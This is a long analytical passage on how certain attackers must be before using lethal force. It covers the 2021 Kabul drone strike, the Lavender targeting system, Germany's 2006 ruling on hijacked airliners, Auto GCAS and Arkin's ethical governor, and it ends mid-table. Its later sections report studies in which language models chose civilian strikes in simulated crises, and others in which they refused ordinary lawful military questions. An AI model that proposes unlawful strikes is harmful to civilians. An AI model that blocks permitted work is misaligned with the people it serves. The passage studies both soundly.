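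Adil Haque, a law professor at Rutgers, derives a demanding standard from the law of war itself. According to an article in Just Security, he combines the presumption that a person whose status is in doubt is a civilian with the duty to take every feasible precaution, so attackers who can find out more before they strike must do so. The article extends this into a sliding scale, on which senior commanders with time, surveillance and several chances to strike may need something close to certainty, whatever the president's rules are called. It cites John Merriam, an American military lawyer, who says reasonableness "may very well approach certainty" at a high level of command but requires much less of a soldier on the ground. Geoffrey Corn, another scholar, would set a definite standard for each kind of situation, with a very high one for irregular enemies far from a battlefield.

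Michael Schmitt and Michael Schauss argued against a fixed number in a 2019 article on uncertainty in the law of targeting. They held that how sure an attacker must be depends on the circumstances, including what the attack would achieve and how much harm a mistake would do. Kaplan's formula partly supports them, because its threshold changes with the harms. But it still gives a definite threshold once someone has stated the harms, so it counts only against using one number for every strike.

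The formula also gives a better reason for the sliding scale than the quality of the evidence does. Suppose that killing the wrong person is ten times as bad as losing the chance to kill a real fighter, so the threshold is 91 per cent. If the attackers have an 80 per cent chance of another opportunity, the expected loss from holding fire is only a fifth as large. The ratio becomes fifty to one and the threshold rises to 98 per cent. Attackers with time to spare should be surer because they lose less by waiting. The threshold falls when waiting would do more harm, but attackers can misjudge that harm as well as the target's identity.

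### The white Toyota in Kabul

On 26 August 2021, during the American evacuation of Afghanistan, a suicide bomber killed 13 American troops and about 170 Afghans at Kabul airport. The military expected another attack and had reports of a white Toyota Corolla, one of the most common cars in the city. On 29 August, drone crews followed a white Corolla for about eight hours. They watched men load it with heavy containers and fired when it pulled into a courtyard near the airport.

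The Pentagon said it had stopped a car bomb, citing a second explosion as evidence. General Mark Milley, the country's top military officer, called the strike "righteous". Reporters then traced the driver, Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid organisation, and found that the containers probably held water. On 17 September the military admitted that it had killed ten civilians, seven of them children, and that Ahmadi probably had no connection with the terrorist group. Two New York Times reports cited in Defense Priorities' *Reevaluating US targeted killing policy* (2024) describe how the operation started with the wrong car and discuss the strike video, which the military later declassified. An Air Force inspector general blamed mistakes in carrying out the operation, poor communication and confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for existing beliefs. He found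 no violation of the law of war, and the Pentagon punished nobody.

The near-certainty rules did not apply to this strike, because the military treated it as self-defence against an imminent attack. The 2017 rules exclude strikes in "unit self-defense", and Biden's memorandum also left agencies free to defend people under imminent threat. The strictest wording therefore applies to planned strikes, when there is time to check, but not to hurried ones, when mistakes are most likely.

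Raising the threshold might not have saved Ahmadi's family, since the crews seem to have been very confident, and a threshold does not protect against misplaced confidence. Even if a bomber would have stopped at several addresses and loaded heavy containers, many innocent drivers do the same, so this behaviour would have been only weak evidence against the driver of any one of the thousands of white Corollas in Kabul.

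High stakes can make weak evidence seem sufficient. Suppose that a commander compares ten deaths from a mistaken strike with about 180 from another bomb like the one at the airport, and that a strike is the only way to stop the car. The threshold for striking is then 10/190, or about 5 per cent. If the danger was real and nothing else could avert it, this threshold is hard to dispute. But a frightened commander who overestimates the danger will accept very thin evidence. *Garner*'s separate requirement that force be necessary is the better safeguard in such a case, because it would rule out the strike if troops could have blocked the road instead.

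### Lavender and a list of 37,000 names

The killing in Kabul was a mistake about one car, but in April 2024 Yuval Abraham, a journalist with +972 Magazine and the Hebrew website Local Call, reported on something closer to a policy of accepting mistakes. Six Israeli intelligence officers told him about Lavender, an AI system that rated people in Gaza by how closely their behaviour resembled that of known militants. Early in the war that began in October 2023, it had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected members of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. The officers said the army approved its wide use after staff checked a sample of several hundred names and found the system about 90 per cent accurate. It wrongly marked some police officers and civil defence workers, whose communication patterns resembled those of militants.

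The army denied this, saying it did not use an AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack, and said analysts had to examine each target independently. The 10 per cent figure still depends on the officers' account.

If they are right, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on the list were not militants. A 91 per cent threshold allows a one-in-eleven risk of error in the weakest case, so even if every name had been exactly at the threshold, only about 3,360 would have been wrong. An average error of 10 per cent therefore means that some names must have been below the threshold, and probably many, because the evidence against others was surely much stronger.

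| Weakest case allowed on the list | Most wrong names to expect among 37,000 |
|---|---|
| 91% (Blackstone's ratio) | about 3,360 |
| 95% | 1,850 |
| 99% | 370 |

At Blackstone's ratio, each person wrongly killed counts as ten units of harm and each militant left alive counts as one. Attacking everyone on the list would do 37,000 units of harm and attacking no one on it would do 33,300, so by this measure the army would have done better to ignore the list than to act on all of it. A list that ranked people by the strength of the evidence against them could still be useful if someone removed those with weak evidence.

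The system may still have been quite accurate by another measure. More than two million people lived in Gaza, so 3,700 wrong names are fewer than two in every thousand people who were not militants. An engineer could say the system correctly cleared 99.8 per cent of civilians, or that one in ten of the people it named was a civilian, but an officer can use only the second figure to judge how much to trust a name on the list.

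These calculations leave out bystanders. The officers told Abraham that in the first weeks the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, and that it often struck the men at home. The New York Times reported in December 2024 that an order issued on the first day of the war had let officers risk killing up to 20 civilians in a strike. The army acknowledged that its rules had changed but said it followed the law. Kaplan's formula can include expected bystander deaths as a harm that occurs even when the target is the right man. If each of these deaths counts as much as a mistaken killing, and the harm ratio is ten, the attacker needs more than 100 per cent certainty once he expects more than one bystander death per ten strikes. Someone who accepts 15 bystander deaths to kill one junior militant is judging that leaving him alive is worse than killing 15 civilians. At that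 weight, the 10 per cent error rate hardly affects the decision.

In August 2025, +972, Local Call and The Guardian reported that an Israeli intelligence database listed about 8,900 named fighters as dead or probably dead that May, when Gaza's health ministry had counted about 53,000 deaths. The army disputed the figures. They do not measure Lavender's errors, because the death count includes bystanders and some of the dead not named in the database may have been fighters.

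The officers also said the human check took about 20 seconds per name, mostly to confirm that the target was a man, because the army knew there were no women among the militants it was looking for. At that speed, one person could approve all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. A second check reduces errors only if it can fail in different ways from the first, as with a second medical test. Confirming that the target is male would catch a phone that a militant had passed to his wife, but not one he had passed to his brother.

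## The German ruling against shooting down a hijacked airliner

Police, presidents and armies mostly argue about how sure they must be that they have the right target. With a hijacked airliner, the passengers are known to be innocent, and the question is whether the state may kill them to save people on the ground. In 2006 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court held that no law may allow this, for reasons that did not depend on how many people would die either way.

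### An order only the defence minister could give

On 5 January 2003, sixteen months after the attacks of 11 September, an armed man hijacked a small plane in Germany. He circled over Frankfurt's banking district and threatened to crash into the European Central Bank unless he was allowed to make a phone call to the United States. The police cleared the city centre while the crews of two fighter jets watched him. After about half an hour it became clear that he was confused and acting alone. The authorities met his demands, and he landed and did not resist arrest.

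The Aviation Security Act of January 2005 set out what the German air force could do about a hijacked plane. Its pilots first had to watch the plane, warn it and try to redirect it. If that failed, they could force it off course, make it land, threaten to shoot or fire warning shots. Section 14(3) let them shoot it down only if "it must be assumed" that someone meant to use it to kill people and nothing else could avert the danger. Only the defence minister, or the cabinet member standing in for him, could give that order.

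President Horst Köhler signed the Act but encouraged the Federal Constitutional Court to review it, according to AviationPros' *Germany's Highest Court Overturns Law Allowing Gov't to Shoot Down Hijacked Airliners*. A group of lawyers and a flight captain then brought a complaint. The judges accepted it because the complainants flew often and could not reasonably be expected to wait until they were aboard a plane the air force was about to destroy.

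In its *Judgment of 15 February 2006*, the Federal Constitutional Court struck down section 14(3) for two reasons, one concerning the division of powers and the other the people on board. On the division of powers, the constitution let the armed forces help with disasters inside Germany, but not with military weapons, and it required the whole cabinet to decide in an emergency affecting several federal states.

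### The passengers as a means

The constitution allows parliament to limit the right to life by statute, so a law that permits killing is not automatically void. But it also makes human dignity inviolable, and the Court has long taken this to mean that the state may not treat a person as a mere object. Passengers on a hijacked plane cannot escape or influence what happens to them. The hijackers already treat them as objects. The Court held that the state would do the same by shooting down the plane, because it would kill them "as a means to save others" and decide alone whether they lived.

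The word "means" is open to doubt, because the air force does not need the passengers' deaths to stop the plane and would shoot just as readily if their seats were empty, whereas someone who uses a hostage as a shield needs the hostage. But the Court also objected that the state would be disposing of the lives of helpless people whom it is obliged to protect, and that objection holds even if their deaths are only a foreseen result of stopping the plane.

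The Court refused to count lives because it held that every human life has equal value and that a person's dignity does not depend on how long they have left to live. The second principle was its main answer to the argument that the passengers are "doomed anyway". If ten minutes of life deserve the same protection as forty years, the state cannot treat the passengers as already dead and consider only the people on the ground.

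The Court also doubted that anyone could know the passengers were doomed. The pilots' association Vereinigung Cockpit told it that a fighter can get only so close to a suspicious airliner, so any view of the hijackers' aims would generally remain speculative until the end. The association's members feared that a minister would give the order too early. The cabin crews' union said that messages must pass from the cabin to the cockpit and then to the ground, while the situation on board can change within seconds. Passengers might also fight back, as they may have done on 11 September before one of the four planes crashed in Pennsylvania.

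These doubts strengthened the Court's conclusion but were not essential to it. The judges found it inconceivable that a statute could authorise the deliberate killing of innocent people in a hopeless situation, "especially when such uncertainties exist". Even if the authorities could see exactly what was happening in the cabin, the objection about dignity would remain.

Some defenders of the Act also argued that anyone who boards a plane consents to the risk, which the Court called "an entirely preposterous fiction". Others argued that the passengers had become part of the weapon, but the Court thought this denied that they were human beings. A third argument was that citizens may have to sacrifice themselves when an attack threatens the state's existence. The judges did not decide whether such a duty exists, because the Act dealt with crimes and accidents that did not threaten the legal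 order as a whole. They also limited their ruling to deployments outside a state of war, and the law of war permits some civilian deaths.

### Why no harm ratio gives the Court's answer

Blackstone's ratio concerns the risk that a judge will convict an innocent man, believing him guilty. A minister who orders the air force to shoot down a hijacked airliner knows that the passengers are innocent. He can be wrong only about the hijackers, who may intend to land. A standard of proof can deal with doubt about the hijackers' intentions, but it does not settle whether the state may knowingly kill innocent people.

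An invented example shows how the two questions differ. An airliner with 150 people on board is heading for a tower with 3,000 people inside, and the air force can shoot it down over empty fields. Shooting kills 150 people for certain, while holding fire kills 3,150 if the hijackers attack and nobody if they are bluffing. If every death counts the same, the minister should shoot once the chance of an attack is above 150/3,150, or about 5 per cent. If the air force shot down twenty-one planes at exactly that threshold, on average twenty of them would otherwise have landed safely and one would have hit the tower.

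The Act required more certainty than this but gave no number. Someone who shares the Court's unease might instead count a passenger killed by the state more heavily than a person killed by the hijackers.

| Weight of a death caused by the state, if a death caused by the hijackers counts as 1 | Threshold for shooting, 3,000 people on the ground | Threshold for shooting, 30,000 people on the ground |
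|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 48% | 5% |
| 100 | never shoot | 50% |

At a weight of a hundred to one, the minister should spare the plane heading for the tower even if he is certain of the attack. If the plane is heading for a stadium with 30,000 people in it, he should shoot at the same weight even if an attack is only as likely as not. With any finite weight, a large enough crowd outweighs the passengers. The Court's rule forbids shooting however large the crowd is, so it cannot be a harm ratio.

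Giving infinite weight to the wrongful killing of a passenger would always forbid shooting down the plane, but it would also forbid any measure with the slightest risk of killing one, including forcing the plane to land. Bentham's objection to ever higher ratios applies here too. The German ruling avoids this problem because it forbids deliberate killing and leaves risky measures to ordinary judgement.

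### More deaths on the ground

The main criticism of the ruling is that it may let more people die. If the hijackers do attack, the passengers die a few minutes later than if the plane had been shot down, and everyone in the tower dies too. The people in the tower have dignity as well, and the state has a duty to protect them.

The Court accepted that duty. It said that the authorities normally have wide discretion over how to protect people, and that in special cases only one effective means may remain. Either way, they may use only means that the constitution allows. Shooting down the plane would withhold protection from the passengers, who are owed it equally, and would also make the state their killer, even if it saved others.

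If killing is worse than failing to prevent a killing, this settles what a law may authorise. Criminal courts rely on a similar idea when they free a man who may attack someone else. That idea is harder to accept when the attack is minutes away and nearly certain, and the judges did not reassure critics about the outcomes. Lepsius, who reviewed the judgment in the *German Law Journal*, wrote that the Court had to decide whether security concerns may override the life of individuals, and that its answer was "definitely not".

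### A plane with only attackers on board

The Court reached the opposite conclusion about a plane carrying only the attackers, or nobody. Shooting down attackers does not treat them as objects, because it holds them responsible for what they chose to do, and they can save themselves at any moment by turning away. Saving lives on the ground is then a strong enough reason to kill them. The judges added that a minister would have to consider people under the flight path, because the experts had advised against shooting when debris was certain to hurt people in a crowded area.

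The Court also put any remaining uncertainty about the suspected hijackers' motives in their own "sphere of responsibility", because if they have been misunderstood, they can show it by landing or changing course when a fighter threatens to fire. This works rather like a burden of proof on the hijacker. It suits a determined terrorist better than someone like the man over Frankfurt, who was confused and turned out to be willing to land. The Court knew that mentally unstable people could cause such incidents, but its argument depends on the hijacker understanding the warning.

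In practice, the exception gave the air force no authority to shoot down a plane, because section 14(3) also violated the division of powers. The whole provision was therefore void, including the part compatible with human dignity.

### The minister who would give the order anyway

The judges declined to say how criminal law should treat a minister who ordered a shootdown despite the ruling, or a pilot who carried it out. Parliament cannot make such a killing lawful. A criminal court could still find that the pilot acted unlawfully but did not deserve punishment, though he could not know beforehand whether it would. American military law similarly distinguishes excused acts from justified ones.

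Politicians soon looked for ways around the judgment. In January 2007 the interior minister, Wolfgang Schäuble, was backing a constitutional amendment to let the military shoot down hijacked aircraft, but the justice minister, Brigitte Zypries, opposed it, according to JURIST's *German justice minister balks at draft constitutional amendment on hijack shoot-downs* (2007). An amendment could have settled the military's role, but it probably could not have removed the objection about dignity, because the constitution forbids amendments that touch that principle.

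That September the defence minister, Franz Josef Jung, told the magazine *Focus* that if there were no other way he would "give the order to shoot it down to protect our people". As quoted in DW's *Breach of Constitution?* (2007), he argued that "other rules apply" when there is a common danger or the democratic order is at risk. His point about the democratic order draws on a question the judges had left open, about attacks that threaten the state itself. But almost any hijacking poses a common danger, and the Court had already ruled on hijackings.

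According to a paper published by the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, Jung also said that he and the air force leadership had decided that only pilots willing to carry out the order should fly. He was referring to the period around the 2006 football World Cup, a few months after the judgment. The association of fighter-jet crews, which had taken part in the Court's hearing, advised pilots to refuse.

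Members of parliament asked the government whether pilots would have to obey an order to shoot, or would be allowed or even required to refuse. German soldiers may ignore an order that violates human dignity, and the Court had just held that a law permitting this order did so. A pilot who refused would therefore have had a strong defence, while one who fired would have had to hope that a court would excuse the act. But the right to refuse would protect nobody if the minister chose pilots for their willingness to obey.

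### What has changed since

The Court softened its position on the military's role in 2012, when its two senates jointly accepted that the armed forces may use military weapons inside Germany in an emergency of catastrophic proportions. In *Application for judicial review submitted by Bavaria and Hesse* (2013), the Federal Constitutional Court announced that it had struck down the defence minister's power to decide alone, in urgent cases, to deploy the armed forces in an emergency affecting several states. It upheld the other provisions it had reviewed. Neither decision revived the power to shoot down planes with passengers aboard.

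Parliament changed the Act again because of drones. Before 2026 the armed forces could force a drone off course or fire warning shots when helping to prevent a disaster, but could not shoot it down. The new section 15a lets them use weapons, or other means such as jammers, against drones to prevent an especially grave accident. The explanatory notes to the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Zweiten Gesetzes zur Änderung des Luftsicherheitsgesetzes* (2025) list conditions close to those of the old section 14(3). It must be reasonable to assume that someone will use the drone against people or critical infrastructure, and force must be the only way to stop it. The air force need not first watch and warn the drone, as it must with other aircraft. The defence ministry can also delegate the decision. Previously the defence minister made it in consultation with the interior minister, a procedure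 the government thought too slow.

The Bundestag passed the amendment on 26 February 2026 with the votes of the governing conservatives and Social Democrats and the far-right AfD, according to Reuters' *Germany expands military powers to fight drones* (2026). The upper house let it through a week later. The amendment covers only unmanned aircraft, so the Act still gives no power to fire on a plane with people on board, even if all of them are attackers.

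When nobody is on board, the decision again mostly means weighing two errors, and wrongly shooting down a hobbyist's drone does little harm unless the debris hits someone. A minister or officer can therefore act with much less certainty than a crewed plane would require. The Left party objected that shooting may be the wrong response even to a real threat, since destroying a drone that carries chemical, biological or radioactive material does not remove the danger. The Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Innenausschusses* (2026) records that the party also thought section 15a went beyond what the constitution allows the military to do at home.

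Parliament also asked the government to consider whether companies that run power stations and other critical infrastructure should be able to stop drones themselves. By September, after several acts of sabotage, the government was discussing new powers with the states, according to *Beratungen über Regeln für private Drohnenabwehr* (2026). The AfD, which favoured the idea, had warned in committee that wrong decisions by private operators could cause damage and disputes over liability.

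## Machines designed to refuse or override a human

After the ruling on hijacked airliners, German pilots could refuse a minister's order to shoot. Hundreds of American fighter jets already carry a machine that can override the pilot, but only to stop the aircraft from hitting the ground. Its designers had to decide whether it was worse for the machine to take control when nothing was wrong or to do nothing while a pilot flew into a hillside.

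### Taking control from the pilot

A fighter pilot in a tight turn can pass out because the acceleration drains blood from the brain. Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* describes an F-16 student who passed out this way. His jet fell from above three miles to below 4,400 feet within seconds, while his instructor radioed him to recover. He was less than four seconds from death when the jet rolled upright, climbed and levelled off.

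The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) saved the student's life. Its software predicts the jet's path and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is close, it prompts the pilot to act. If he does nothing, it rolls the wings level, pulls up hard and then returns control to him. The pilot can override the system, according to *Auto GCAS*, a page by Lockheed Martin, one of its developers.

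The system has three requirements, in order of priority: "do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions". It must never put the aircraft out of control or exceed what the aircraft and the pilot can stand. It must stay in the background while the pilot flies low, fights other aircraft or attacks ground targets. Preventing a crash, the system's purpose, comes last. FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, a page by engineers who are building open-source versions, explains that the software switches itself off if it cannot confirm that its orientation sensors are right, because a mistaken manoeuvre could fly the jet into the ground. It also does nothing in any other case of doubt.

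This ranking would be absurd if it compared only the harm from each error, since a needless pull-up usually takes a few seconds of the pilot's time and a crash the system fails to prevent kills him. The engineers rank avoiding interference above preventing collisions because pilots turn off a system that keeps interfering, and it then can't protect them. Epps similarly judged Blackstone's maxim by how people would respond to the rule over time.

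Few people die because of this ranking, since the system waits until the last moment when pulling up would still work. By then, nearly every pilot who was going to notice the ground has noticed it, so a crash is almost certain unless the system acts. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* states that the system can prevent 98 per cent of such crashes.

In tests that ended in 2010, the system made 1,670 automatic pull-ups without a failure. The Air Force put it into service in late 2014 and had credited it with four saves by 2016. Lockheed Martin later counted 12 aircraft and 13 pilots saved, and the laboratory counted 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. Both counts come from undated pages and may be old. Either count already exceeds the ten lives that the Air Force expected the system to save over the F-16's remaining service.

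There seems to be no official figure for needless activations. A pilot quoted by Fighter Sweep, an aviation website, recalled three in 1,000 hours of flying by his unit. According to Edwards Air Force Base, engineers have adjusted the path predictions and altitude margins since 2010 to reduce needless activations without giving up protection. Lyons, Ho and colleagues, who studied test pilots' trust in the system, list "nuisance budget" among their keywords, which suggests that the designers set a limit on needless activations.

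If the pilot's figure held for 600 aircraft that each flew 200 hours a year, the fleet would have about 360 needless pull-ups a year, compared with a dozen saves over several years. A machine whose designers ranked "do not interfere" above "prevent collisions" could therefore still interfere needlessly far more often than it prevented a collision. Most people would accept that, as they do with screening for a rare disease.

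### The ethical governor

Auto GCAS overrides a pilot to save the pilot's life. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, designed software to stop an armed robot from killing someone. He developed the idea with US Army funding and described it in his 2009 book *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*. He called the software an *ethical governor*, after the device that keeps a steam engine from running too fast.

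The governor sits between the software that proposes a strike and the weapon. It first checks the proposal against prohibitions taken from the law of war and the mission's rules of engagement, which are a military's own instructions on when its forces may shoot, and blocks the strike if it breaches any of them. It then looks for a rule or order that requires the strike, and blocks it if there is none. Finally, it estimates the harm to civilians and protected buildings for different weapons and aiming points, and blocks the strike if every option would do too much harm for the target's military importance.

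In one demonstration, based on a 2006 incident in Afghanistan, a simulated drone found enemy fighters gathered in a cemetery, and the governor blocked the strike because the rules protected the site.

If the robot is not confident enough that the target is legitimate, it holds fire and tries to get better evidence, for example by moving closer. Arkin thought a robot could wait because, unlike a frightened soldier, it does not need to protect itself. His governor therefore places the burden of proof on firing, whereas the manifest illegality test places it on refusing.

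Arkin's design contains no fixed harm ratio because he left the threshold to the people who write the rules. A human operator could overrule the governor and take responsibility for the strike. The governor remained a prototype that ran in simulation. Even a perfect version would have depended on data from the robot's sensors and software. If they had labelled Zemari Ahmadi's water containers in Kabul as explosives, the governor would have evaluated the strike as an attack on a car bomb and might well have approved it.

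### The case for a machine that says no

In *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders* (2021), Grimal and Pollard propose giving future robots much more independence. These robots would have enough judgement to count, at first sight, as conscious, and would refuse orders that break the law of war. Grimal and Pollard argue that commanders' existing duty to take feasible precautions will eventually require them to use such robots and respect their refusals.

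Grimal and Pollard think the robot should also reject a lawful order that shows signs of human error, such as a commander acting out of revenge or to save himself. But an angry commander may still have chosen the right target, so this rule makes sense only if forgoing a lawful strike does little harm. They test the idea on an order to launch nuclear weapons, where a wrongful launch could be so much worse than a delay that almost any doubt should prevent the launch. Even there, refusing could do harm, because an enemy who expected a refusal would have less reason to fear retaliation.

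They compare their robot to an aircraft's anti-stall system, which lowers the nose when a pilot lets it rise too far, and acknowledge that such systems can fail. On the Boeing 737 Max, one of these systems responded to false sensor readings by pushing the nose down, and two crashes killed 346 people. A machine that corrects human errors can also make its own, which is a good reason to put "do no harm" first.

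Grimal and Pollard would divide the judgement among several independent systems, each responsible for one check, to keep the robot from adding to the confusion of war. This could also make the robot refuse more lawful orders. Suppose there are five checks, any of which can block an order, and each wrongly rejects 2 per cent of lawful orders. If their mistakes are independent, the robot will wrongly refuse almost 10 per cent of lawful orders. The extra checks may not catch many more unlawful orders, because an order to shell a hospital, for example, normally fails the check for protected sites but passes the check for revenge.

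### What the human loses

Some people object to refusal even when the machine is right. Holland Michel argued in *Autonomous Refusal in Lethal Weapons* (2026) that stopping a person from breaking the law is not the same as enabling him to follow it. If a weapon blocks every unlawful strike, its commander may seem to respect the law, but he can no longer choose to do so. Holland Michel calls the commander's conduct neither compliance nor non-compliance but "some third thing". Holland Michel thinks this makes it harder for armies to use autonomous weapons lawfully, because the accepted standards depend on people deliberately following the rules.

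A human soldier who refuses an unlawful order also stops her commander from breaking the law, and nobody thinks she has damaged his ability to follow it. If a machine that refuses is different, it may be because commanders come to rely on it. If a careful commander gives one unlawful order in a thousand and the machine catches 90 per cent of them, only one unlawful strike goes ahead for every ten thousand orders. But if he trusts the machine, stops checking, and gives twenty unlawful orders in a thousand, two in a thousand go ahead, twice as many as when he was careful and had no machine. Holland Michel's own objection is about agency and would apply even if the machine caught every unlawful order. It carries less weight with anyone who thinks the law of war exists mainly to protect the potential victims of war.

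Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, worry about strikes that a machine would have no legal reason to refuse. The law of war permits soldiers to attack enemy fighters but does not oblige them to. A sniper who sees an enemy soldier bathing in a river may lawfully shoot him or let him go. Shany and Shereshevsky consider this freedom essential to human dignity and to keeping some humanity in war. They fear that autonomous weapons would use force to the full extent the law allows, and they would object to such weapons even if the weapons followed the law better than people do.

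Arkin's governor is an example of what Shany and Shereshevsky fear, because it has no basis for withholding fire once an order requires a strike and no rule forbids it. An engineer could add a rule against shooting bathers, but Shany and Shereshevsky value the choice as well as the result, and a rule written months earlier does not involve a choice about the particular man being targeted.

Their argument also affects the meaning of *wrongful refusal*. If sparing a lawful target can be the better act, some refusals counted as errors are not moral errors, and an engineer who assigns the same harm to each of these errors overlooks that difference. But the argument is stronger when a soldier is permitted to attack than when she is ordered to. An American soldier who spares a man she has lawful orders to shoot risks a court-martial, so the freedom to spare a target belongs mainly to commanders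 and to soldiers whose orders leave them some discretion.

### Asking language models to break the law of war

Chatbots already refuse some requests, and since 2025 researchers have tested how they respond to military ones. These models answer in text and do not fire weapons, but according to Shoker and Dorsey's *Testing the Limits*, American forces have used language models to help identify and prioritise targets in Iran.

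Mavi, Găitan and Coronado (2025), in *From Rogue to Safe AI*, wrote 322 requests that violate the 161 customary rules of war that the ICRC compiled, including a request for ways to disguise fighters as civilians. They put each request to eight models once, without follow-up questions, and had three other models vote on whether the answer was a refusal. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused every request. The French model Mistral Large refused least often, at 89 per cent, and went along with about 36 of the 322.

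Some models rarely gave a reason for refusing. OpenAI's o3-mini refused 99 per cent of the requests but gave a reason in only 8 per cent of cases. A commander who gets a bare refusal cannot easily tell whether the machine has detected a hospital or reacted to a word in the order. Explanations are easy to get, at least in text. When Mavi and colleagues added general instructions about the law of war, the share of requests that Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused with an explanation rose from 25 to 98 per cent.

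The requests resembled manifestly unlawful orders. Few real orders are so clearly illegal, and models do much worse when they have to recognise the illegality themselves. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested three models that chose military actions over many turns in 90 simulated crises. Nobody asked them to break the law, but all three attacked civilian targets, with breach rates from 17 to 67 per cent. Meta's Llama 3.1 chose an average of 3.5 civilian strikes per simulation, and Google's Gemini 2.5 chose 0.9. The models also accepted more harm to civilians as the crises went on. Training models to refuse unlawful requests does little to prevent unlawful strikes that the models propose themselves.

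*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945, with the names removed. Experts in military law wrote checklists for judging whether each recommended action was lawful, and a panel of three models applied them. One weakness is that all three were also among the nine. The table shows six of the nine models.

| Model | Scenarios refused | Compliance with the law of war |
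|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 18.4% | 88.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.3% | 85.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.1% | 92.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.4% | 82.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.5% | 31.0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.7% | 38.5% |

The three models that refused most often also complied best, probably because their developers had put more work into both, so Li and colleagues go too far in concluding that refusal rates are "completely decoupled" from compliance. But refusals did not track the law closely. GPT-5.4 Pro refused more than twice as often as Claude Opus 4.6 and complied less well. The three commercial models, which ranked highest, all refused scenarios linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, while no model refused any set in the former Soviet Union, although these involved similar violence. This suggests that some refusals depended on the political sensitivity of the topic rather than on whether the order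 was lawful.

The two models at the bottom are small enough to run on a laptop. Software on a drone might have to be that small too, if the enemy could jam the drone's radio link. Compressing the models further to save memory made them worse, and Llama-3.2-3B's compliance fell from 31 to 7.5 per cent.

### Refusing lawful requests

A model that refused every request would have earned a perfect score from Mavi and colleagues, so researchers also need to measure how often models refuse requests they should answer. For *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026), FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues asked US Army veterans to write 221 questions that troops might realistically ask, then put them to 31 publicly available models. DeepSeek R1 refused the fewest, 26 per cent, and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite refused the most, 98 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 refused 95 per cent.

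The veterans were looking for questions that a model was likely to refuse, so these rates do not show how often models refuse ordinary military work. FitzGerald and his co-authors work for EdgeRunner AI, which develops military models, so they have a commercial interest in showing that civilian models refuse too much.

In *ARMOR 2025*, Johns, Jin and colleagues (2026) gave 21 models 519 multiple-choice questions drawn from American military manuals on the law of war, the rules of engagement and professional ethics. One question asked what limits an attack likely to kill 15 civilians. The correct answer was to weigh the expected harm against the military advantage and take feasible precautions. Refusal rates ranged from zero to 1.7 per cent, but the researchers had removed violent wording from the questions so that it would not trigger the models' safety training.

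DeepSeek R1 refused 26 per cent of the veterans' questions in one test and 1.3 per cent of the multiple-choice questions in the other. So a model has no single rate of wrongful refusal, just as a court has no fixed error count ratio. The rate depends on what people ask and how they phrase it. These results also don't give both error rates for any one model, because none of the eight models that Mavi and colleagues tested was among FitzGerald's 31. All the models in both tests are older than the strongest models of late 2026, which may behave differently.

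FitzGerald and colleagues want military models to reach "zero refusals". A model that never refuses will also help with every unlawful request, so this goal gives no weight to wrongful compliance by the machine and leaves the whole judgement to the soldier who asks. That is defensible for a reference tool that explains how a weapon works, but much harder to defend for a machine that fires the weapon.

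Johns and colleagues count every refusal on their test as a failure, but they do not want a machine that always complies. They suggest a separate program that checks a model's output against military rules and passes uncertain cases to a human. Asking a human avoids both wrongful action and wrongful inaction if the human has time to think.

### Any lawful use, and no published number

The Pentagon and one of its suppliers, the AI company Anthropic, have fought over who sets these limits. In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic make its models available for "any lawful use", without restrictions imposed by the company. Opinio Juris' *The Pentagon/Anthropic Clash Over Military AI Guardrails* (2026) reports the officials' argument that military operations unfold in grey zones and that the company's conditions were unrealistic. Under the Pentagon's formula, any refusal of a lawful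 order is an error. A company that rules out some lawful uses, such as weapons that fire without human involvement, accepts some of those errors to avoid worse ones. Neither position includes a figure for how many lawful strikes a machine should forgo to prevent one unlawful strike.

No developer or government appears to have published such a ratio for lethal orders. Governments have instead described the human role in words, and an article on The Cove, an Australian Army website for professional discussion, compares several of their phrases. The United States requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", Britain "appropriate human oversight" and NATO "appropriate levels of judgment and care". In September 2025, 42 states called for "meaningful human control". Australia has not yet published a standard for strikes that AI recommends. Shoker, who used to work at OpenAI,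 and Dorsey write that the tests developers use to decide whether a model is safe enough to sell leave out international law and military decisions.

The article on The Cove describes a hypothetical commander who has ninety seconds to approve a recommended target. The software reports a confidence of 0.94, but the commander has no guidance on whether that is enough. If recommendations with that score are correct 94 per cent of the time, then by Kaplan's formula it is enough when killing the wrong person is no more than about fifteen times as bad as letting a real target go.

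## What carries over to a machine and where the comparison fails

A commander who accepts Blackstone's ratio of ten to one still has to know whom it protects. In a criminal trial, that is clearly the accused. When a machine receives an order to strike, either the person targeted or the order itself could take the place of the accused.

### Who or what is on trial

If the person targeted is in the defendant's position, the claim against him is that the law of war allows the machine to attack him. The machine must be sure of this before it acts, so it must refuse if in doubt. The law of war similarly requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt.

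Suppose the machine treats the order as the defendant, charged with being unlawful. Military law presumes that orders are lawful, much as a court presumes that a defendant is innocent, so the machine acquits the order unless the evidence against it is overwhelming. Acquitting the order means carrying it out, so the machine obeys when in doubt.

An engineer could apply a harm ratio of ten to either version. If the person is the accused, the machine strikes only if it is more than 91 per cent sure that the order is lawful. If the order is the accused, the machine refuses only if it is more than 91 per cent sure that the order is unlawful, so it strikes whenever the chance that the order is lawful is above 9 per cent.

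| Probability that the order is lawful | If the person is the accused | If the order is the accused |
|---|---|---|
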